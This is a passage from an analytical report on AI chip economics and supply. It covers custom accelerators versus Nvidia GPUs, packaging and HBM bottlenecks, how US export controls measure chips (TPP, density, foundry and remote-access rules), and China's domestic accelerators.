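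Later deals make it harder to say who owns the chips. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' losses, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom therefore bears much of the risk that no other customer will want the chips.

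Other large companies are also adopting TPUs. TPUs already run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer the 8t and 8i in its cloud from 2027. Oracle will be the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them.

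Amazon rents out Trainium chips but is not known to sell them, so wider use of the chips doesn't change who owns them. Epoch AI roughly guesses that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon capacity, according to Augment Pulse, and the two companies aimed to have 1 gigawatt of Trainium capacity running by the end of the year.

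OpenAI has designed its own chip with Broadcom. Parekh writes that at the end of October 2026 OpenAI still expected to deploy it by the end of the year. Epoch AI describes Groq, the maker of one of the best-known independent accelerators, as "quasi-acquired" by Nvidia, which now sells Groq 3 racks alongside its Rubin GPUs.

### How many chips pay for a design

Whether designing a chip pays off depends on how many the company will use. Let F be the cost of the design, P the price of a GPU, c the price the company pays for its own chip, and r the work its chip does relative to the GPU. The company breaks even at this number of chips:

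$$N=\frac{F}{rP-c}$$

Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. The midpoint of the GB200's price range is $37,500. SemiAnalysis puts Ironwood about 10% behind the GB200 in peak speed and memory bandwidth, so r is 0.9. The table assumes that the design and its software cost $1 billion.

| Case | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even |
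|---|---|---|
| Chip does 90% of a GB200's work | $21,750 | 46,000 |
| Chip does 50% of a GB200's work | $6,750 | 148,000 |
| 90%, but Nvidia halves its price | $4,875 | 205,000 |
| 90%, but Nvidia charges $12,800 | none | never |

If the design costs $2 billion, or has only a 50% chance of producing a usable chip, the numbers in the last column double. A chip that does less than about a third of a GB200's work never pays for itself, however many the company makes. Poor software can reduce a chip's output below that threshold even if its hardware is fast.

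Google received about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, so a $1 billion design cost spread over one year's chips would add only $500 to each. Tesla's training fleet in September 2025 was equivalent to 120,000 H100s, or roughly 50,000 GB200s. The savings from replacing that entire fleet with Tesla's own chips would barely cover the cost of designing one generation, and the company would then need another design to keep up.

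A company with a large fleet can't always count on demand for a chip other than Nvidia's. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, but it rents them to customers whose programs may depend on Nvidia's CUDA, so it can't assume that they would accept another chip. Google and Amazon can use a new chip in their own services first and offer it to outside customers later.

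Broadcom's margin is the largest part of what Google pays for a TPU. Amazon avoids much of this cost because it bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and gives its outside partners smaller margins. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $4,000 for a Trainium2.

### Nvidia's pricing power

Custom chips give Nvidia's largest customers an alternative, and Nvidia is losing share. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, expects it could lose more after Huang's resignation in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026).

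The price of Anthropic's first TPU purchase suggests that outside buyers can benefit too. Anthropic paid $10 billion for 400,000 chips, or about $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Anthropic therefore paid a little over half as much per chip for about 90% of the peak speed, although its racks reportedly have a simpler network.

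Nvidia could respond by cutting prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a price of $12,800 would still be twice the manufacturing cost and would eliminate Google's saving in the table. The GB200's price also covers some server parts that the $6,400 leaves out, so twice the full cost would be somewhat higher.

Nvidia has had little reason to cut its prices. Its data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of the year, according to Epoch AI. Google's sales don't force Nvidia to charge less while buyers take every chip that either company can make.

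Competition has been easier to see in financing. Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre that will use only Nvidia chips, Parekh writes. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, and an analyst quoted in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* said Broadcom was having to follow Nvidia's example. Such support can act as a discount because it helps customers borrow without lowering the price of a chip.

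Lenders also see a difference between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs would be harder than GPUs to lease to someone else because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports. Higher borrowing costs or the cost of guarantees may therefore offset part of the TPUs' lower price.

### Why data-centre owners may gain

If Nvidia loses pricing power, much of it could pass to companies that already own data centres. Google designs TPUs, rents them out and develops models that compete with those of its customers. If its chips are cheaper than GPUs, Google can charge less for its own AI services or keep the difference as profit, which a company with a small fleet of chips can't do.

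Nvidia benefits from having many customers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few giant buyers don't dominate the market. These investments spread ownership of compute but also protect Nvidia's sales. SemiAnalysis says cloud companies that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, have a strong incentive not to install TPUs. If Nvidia became much weaker, some of these companies might lose their most important backer.

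Direct sales of TPUs may make ownership of AI compute less concentrated. Anthropic says it is moving from renting everything in the cloud to dedicated data centres and chips that it leases itself. That gives it more control over how it uses the chips, but it still depends on Google for the design and Broadcom for delivery. The hyperscalers' share of ownership rose from 63% to 71% in a period when Google and Amazon kept all their chips. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, up from 0.3 in the second half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. If sales grow that fast, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall even as Google's share of supply rises.

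### The same foundry, packaging and memory

Very few companies supply the manufacturing, packaging and memory that accelerators and GPUs both need. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. It also packages most AI chips, using a method called CoWoS that places the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Three companies supply the HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier.

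Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced chip production. Makers of phones and PCs use much of the rest of that production, so AI companies can get more chips by outbidding them. They can't do this for packaging and HBM, because they already take nearly all of both.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production until early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became scarcer, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. HBM rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over the same two years, the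 four designers' annual spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion.

Nvidia's size helps it secure these parts. It has booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 780,000 to 900,000 a year. Nvidia's order would fill nearly all of that, so its competitors' growth depends on TSMC adding capacity and on finding other packagers. Google, for example, will reportedly use Intel's packaging for its next TPU.

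## The text of US export controls: how the law measures a chip

TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, but the US government decides which of them may go to China. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product can fall under the rule even if it contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. All advanced chip factories depend on American tools or software, so the rule covers GPUs and accelerators, whoever designs them.

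The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the detailed controls. It lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090, and exporters need a licence to send the most powerful of these to China and several dozen other countries. Whether a chip belongs on the list depends mainly on two numbers.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The first number is total processing performance (TPP):

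$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{peak MACs per second (in trillions)}\times\text{bit length}$$

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations per second, so the result is the same. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia's B300 reaches 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 54,000. The rule excludes speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros.

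The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used from about the 16 nm node onwards. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding memory or cheap, older silicon.

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. A second category, 3A090.b, covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this second category a "gray zone", in which sellers must notify BIS first and may then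 face restrictions.

The table applies both measures to seven chips, using the makers' peak speeds and, for Galileo, the simulated design's.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | not published | | 7.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
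| Groq, first generation | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | 80 (SRAM) |
| Galileo G7 (12 nm, simulated) | 324 at 16 bits | 5,184 | 498 | 10.4 | |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | about 590 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The A100 is just above both limits. The TPU v4 is below the 4,800 limit, although it trained both networks in Google's comparison faster than the A100 did. It falls in the stricter category only because of its density.

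### What the two numbers leave out

Both formulas treat GPUs and accelerators the same way. The regulation lists both kinds of chip among its examples, along with neural processors and reconfigurable chips. A company that replaces its GPUs with chips of its own design therefore stays under the same limits.

The formulas also count a gain from better design the same way as a gain from better transistors. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 2.4, so it is in neither category. Galileo, a design for the same node, has a TPP above 4,800. If someone manufactured it and it worked as simulated, it would need the same licence as an H100. Limits on performance can therefore cover a specialised chip made on an old node, which a ban on chips from the newest nodes would miss.

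Neither formula includes memory. The first Groq chip has 38% of the H100's TPP but 24 times its memory bandwidth, so ranking chips by TPP can put them in the wrong order for decode with few users.

### The interconnect limit of 2022

The first AI chip rule, which BIS issued in October 2022, already used the product of speed and bit length, with the same limit of 4,800, but it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This second condition singled out chips suited to large training clusters. Nvidia's A100 had links at exactly 600. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400, and later the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but links at 400 instead of 900.

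The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it legal. Slower links hurt training, though programmers can rearrange the work so that chips exchange less data. BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide nearly comparable training capability. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) therefore dropped the interconnect condition and added performance density as a measure.

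The density limit makes it harder to avoid the rules by selling smaller chips. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0, so all three would need licences. To leave both categories, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more must have a density below 3.2, which requires at least 500 square millimetres of silicon. Buyers can still get the same total arithmetic from such chips, but they need many more of them and pay for much more silicon.

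### The H20 as a test of the metric

Nvidia built the H20 to fit these limits, using a full-size H100 die with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is about 1% below 2,400, where the second category begins, and its density is below 3.2. But Nvidia gave it 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, 19% higher than the H100's.

The table uses the roofline model to estimate how that combination performs on the earlier example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The times leave out the key-value cache.

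| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Time per token for a single user | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Arithmetic for a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 0.58 s | 3.9 s |
| Batch at which decode becomes compute-bound | 295 | 37 |
| Conversations of 8,192 tokens that fit in memory | 7 | 19 |

The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. It processes prompts that much faster and would have a similar lead in compute-bound training, but the H20 is faster in decode for any batch of up to about 44 users. TPP was a good measure of what BIS wanted to restrict in 2022, when its main concern was training, but it is a poor measure of a chip's value for answering users. Seven H20s have roughly the same TPP as one H100 but more than eight times the memory bandwidth.

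### Memory enters the rules

BIS first restricted memory itself in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the items that the rule added or revised. The limit for HBM is 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers about 670 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or three times the limit.

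The control doesn't apply to HBM that is already in the same package as a processor. So for several months, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy HBM for its own accelerator but not to buy an H20 with 96 GB of it attached. The rule restricted China's access to memory, but it also protected Nvidia's position in China.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the published thresholds. The government reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

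The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS used to presume that it would deny licence applications for it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, are both below these limits.

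Exporters have to keep sales of a chip to China and Macau to no more than half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and those sales must not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of every shipment, and do so in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the country on its way to China. The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the chips can't go to military users.

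The bandwidth limit would stop Nvidia from repeating the H20 with newer memory. A chip with a TPP of 15,000 and Rubin's bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second would meet the TPP limit but exceed the bandwidth limit. But BIS counts only bandwidth to DRAM chips, so the first Groq chip, whose 80 terabytes per second come from SRAM, has none under the rule. The January rule also doesn't add bandwidth to the 3A090 thresholds, so TPP and density still determine whether a chip is on the list. Bandwidth affects how BIS treats an application.

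Amazon's Trainium3 shows that rules written for chips that are sold can fit accelerators badly. It has a TPP of about 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second, both within the January limits. But its sales to China could be no more than half of its shipments to US customers, and Amazon isn't known to sell Trainium chips to anyone. Read literally, the rule would set a China quota close to zero, however many chips Amazon made for itself.

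### The foundry presumption

A foundry can't easily check the TPP of a chip it makes for another company. BIS (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry to examine a customer's design file, and that the file is hard to judge anyway. A customer can also understate the chip's performance, or order a modest die and have another company package several together. The 2023 rules told foundries to treat a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

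The foundry rule of January 2025 therefore shifts the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. As first written, the rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorised" status.
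- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

BIS chose the node and the transistor count because manufacturers can verify both. The foundry calculates the count by multiplying the process's transistor density by the die area, so it doesn't need to know what the transistors do. Chips without HBM get a higher limit of 35 billion transistors from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

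A transistor count, however, underestimates the performance of accelerators. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992. Google's TPU v4 has 22 billion and a TPP of 4,400, and the first Groq chip has 26.8 billion and a TPP of 6,000. Per transistor, the two accelerators have more than twice the A100's TPP. Both would pass the 30-billion test, although their performance puts them in the stricter category. When such a chip passes, the foundry again has to rely on what the designer tells it, though shipping the chip to China still requires a licence.

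BIS can avoid the problem by approving the designer instead of checking each chip. Its original list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, so the companies behind most of the accelerators in this reference can order chips without relying on a transistor count. Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries. They can't have a parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and they must give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

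Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied keep authorised status, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

A further rule in November 2026 removed both transistor-count routes for designers located, or with their ultimate parent, in China, other countries already subject to licence requirements, or five newly restricted countries, according to National Law Review (2026). These designers generally need to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence for any 3A090.a chip made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going.

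This closes the gap for Chinese accelerators that use few transistors, but it also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. Habana, the maker of Gaudi, was an Israeli start-up before Intel bought it. A similar company today would need BIS's approval, or a licence, before TSMC could deliver its first data-centre chip. Large American designers don't face this delay, which adds to the advantage they already have from their scale.

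### Twelve million TPP of rented compute

Until late 2026, BIS focused on where chips went and who bought them. Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, also controls who uses the computing power. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, following an executive order.

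An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) divides the threshold by the TPP of an H100 and a B300 to find how many of each exceed it. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

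| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Their combined memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,540 |
| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 | 2,400 |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 2,001 | 160,000 (SRAM) |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1,780 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 | 1,890 |

The H100 and Ironwood clusters are similar in bandwidth as well as TPP, so the threshold treats this GPU and this accelerator equally. The Groq cluster has about 60 times the H100 cluster's bandwidth but less than 1% of its memory capacity. H20s may not count toward the total, because the rule adds up the TPP of 3A090 chips and the H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds.

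The threshold is low by the standards of 2026. The 758 H100s would fit into 95 of Nvidia's servers, which together are rated at about 1.1 megawatts. Earlier BIS guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold, and two racks of Rubin GPUs are enough to cross it.

A cluster of that size could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s. At the same speed per chip, 758 H100s could do that in about five months. BIS says the rule prevents access to a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, and the DeepSeek figure supports the claim about training. TPP is again a poor guide to how much capacity the chips provide for answering users' questions.

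If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the original sale, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip moves. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Separate sites count as one data centre if they share resources and workloads over a network.

Some kinds of access remain outside the rule. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Unconnected data centres each have their own threshold, so ten of them could each rent out 750 H100s. Operators can also apply for an exclusion if the chips only run a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content. The exclusion doesn't apply to systems that generate new content.

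### New destinations and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to reach restricted buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need the licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports with each product's TPP, the quantity, the destination and the parties involved. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

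At the same time, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners and caps for many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It would also have let any one customer outside the embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

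The November rule's threshold is less than half that figure, but it limits how much computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies at any one time, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a customer received in a year. A French or Japanese data centre that serves no restricted companies can now buy as many chips as it likes without a licence.

### Can BIS regulate renting?

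The government argues that remote access defeats the purpose of the existing controls. A Chinese company that can't buy H100s gets the same computing power by renting them in Malaysia, and could use it for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule aligns protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

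WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has authority over cloud access. The law lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user none of these things. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, but Congress hasn't passed it.

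The argument seems weakest against the part of the rule that covers new shipments, because BIS already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them, and shipping a chip is plainly an export. But when a data-centre owner that bought its chips years ago signs a new customer, BIS has to call the change of customer a "transfer", and a court might not accept that description.

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this requirement has always covered shipments to a foreign data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS had given companies reason to think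 that the 2023 rule didn't cover rentals of computing power, and many had read it that way.

Compliance will be difficult even if the rule survives in court. Suppose an American company sells servers to a data centre in Norway, which rents them to a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company. The seller is supposed to find out about the Chinese company. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

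Existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to ask for such information, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Operators also have to decide whether they need a licence by February, but the "significant" computing power that triggers this deadline is not clearly defined. BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. The rule is already binding, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

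## China under chip controls: domestic accelerators, imports and rented compute

US rules cut most Chinese chip designers off from TSMC's leading processes and from foreign HBM. Their chips are therefore a test of whether good design can make up for less advanced manufacturing. The test is imperfect because Chinese AI companies also use Nvidia GPUs that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, many Chinese chips contain foreign parts, and the state subsidises the industry.

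### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, or a seventh of the world's stock.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
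| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, which starts from the workloads of China's AI companies instead of counting chips, also came to 2.8 million. Its author calls it the less precise of the two, so the agreement only weakly supports the figure.

Chinese designers supplied about a third of the total, and Huawei's Ascend accelerators make up 78% of that third. But even these chips are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that Huawei had used shell companies to get about 3 million dies from TSMC, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks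 of HBM before the US ban took effect.

H100-equivalents understate China's legal imports. China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. But their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.8 million H100s, which may make them the most useful chips in the country for answering users' questions.

State support makes it even harder to isolate the effect of good design. China's third national chip fund started in 2024 with $47.5 billion, according to AI Central. Tao (2025) writes in *China's AI compute centers* that more than 30 cities, encouraged by subsidies, were developing AI computing centres by late 2025.

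### Huawei's chips of 2026

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The last two columns show roofline estimates for the earlier example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (quadrillion per second) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Time per token, one user | Prompt of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
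| Ascend 910C | 0.76 (at 16 bits) | 128 | 3.2 | 22 ms | 1.5 s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 128 | 1.6 | 44 ms | 1.1 s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 | 4 | 17.5 ms | 1.1 s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | 80 | 3.35 | 21 ms | 0.6 s |
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 | 180 | 8 | 9 ms | 0.3 s |

Based on Huawei's claimed peak performance, the 950DT should decode slightly faster than an H100 but take twice as long to process a prompt. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach their claimed peaks in practice.

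Huawei designed the 950 around what its suppliers can make. The 950PR, the version for prefill, can use slower memory, which leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to the LPDDR in phones, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls it HBM. Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory.

The logic dies also shrank, from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work and 35% of the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C. But the smaller dies reduce speed, with a 950 counting as half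 an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters.

Huawei used some of the 950's smaller die for hardware that supports SIMT, the style of programming that CUDA uses, to make the chip easier to program. This made the chip less specialised than it could have been, but Huawei evidently thought the flexibility was worth the area, even though it was short of good silicon.

Other Chinese designers sell much less powerful chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head had sold 470,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Cambricon's average chip was equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, and the other three companies' average chips were equivalent to between 13% and 17% of one.

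Memory shortages have also made Chinese chips expensive. Prices rose by 20 to 50% in two months, according to Reuters reporting in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), and Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the chip the same bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar and less than a sixth of its 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

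### Thousands of weaker chips in one system

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that weaker chips need not hold China back. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that AI is a parallel computing problem, so Chinese companies could use four or ten times as many chips. Huawei's large systems follow this approach. The table assumes that the new SuperPoD uses 950DTs and the Blackwell rack uses B300s.

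| System | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | Link per chip (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 295 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,140 | 32.8 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 164 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 637 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

One Huawei SuperPoD can do as much arithmetic as 25 Nvidia Blackwell racks and has the memory bandwidth of 57. But the links inside an Nvidia rack let all 72 GPUs send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and data for a distant chip may have to queue. Mixture-of-experts models could suit this design if Huawei's software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth figures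 needed to judge it.

A comparison per watt has to rely on an estimate. If the 950, a 7 nm-class chip, does as many 8-bit operations per watt as Nvidia's 7 nm A100, the chips in a SuperPoD would draw about 5.3 megawatts. B300s with the same total speed would need about 2.5 megawatts, and Rubins about 1.1. The 950 may be more or less efficient than the A100, and these figures leave out networks and cooling.

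At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 2.7 megawatts that a SuperPoD draws compared with B300s would cost about $1.9 million a year, far less than the roughly $300 million for its 8,192 950DTs. Getting the chips is harder than powering them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs, which together would have less than 1% of the compute that Nvidia ships that year.

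### Production, yields and memory

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia is expected to ship. Epoch AI divides the Ascends by their source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 |
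| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Roughly two-fifths of the year's compute depends on foreign HBM. The chips with Chinese HBM total only 120,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

Other estimates are similarly low. In congressional testimony in June 2026, Feith cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that put Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of American output. The Council on Foreign Relations made more generous assumptions about Huawei's production but still projected that its computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

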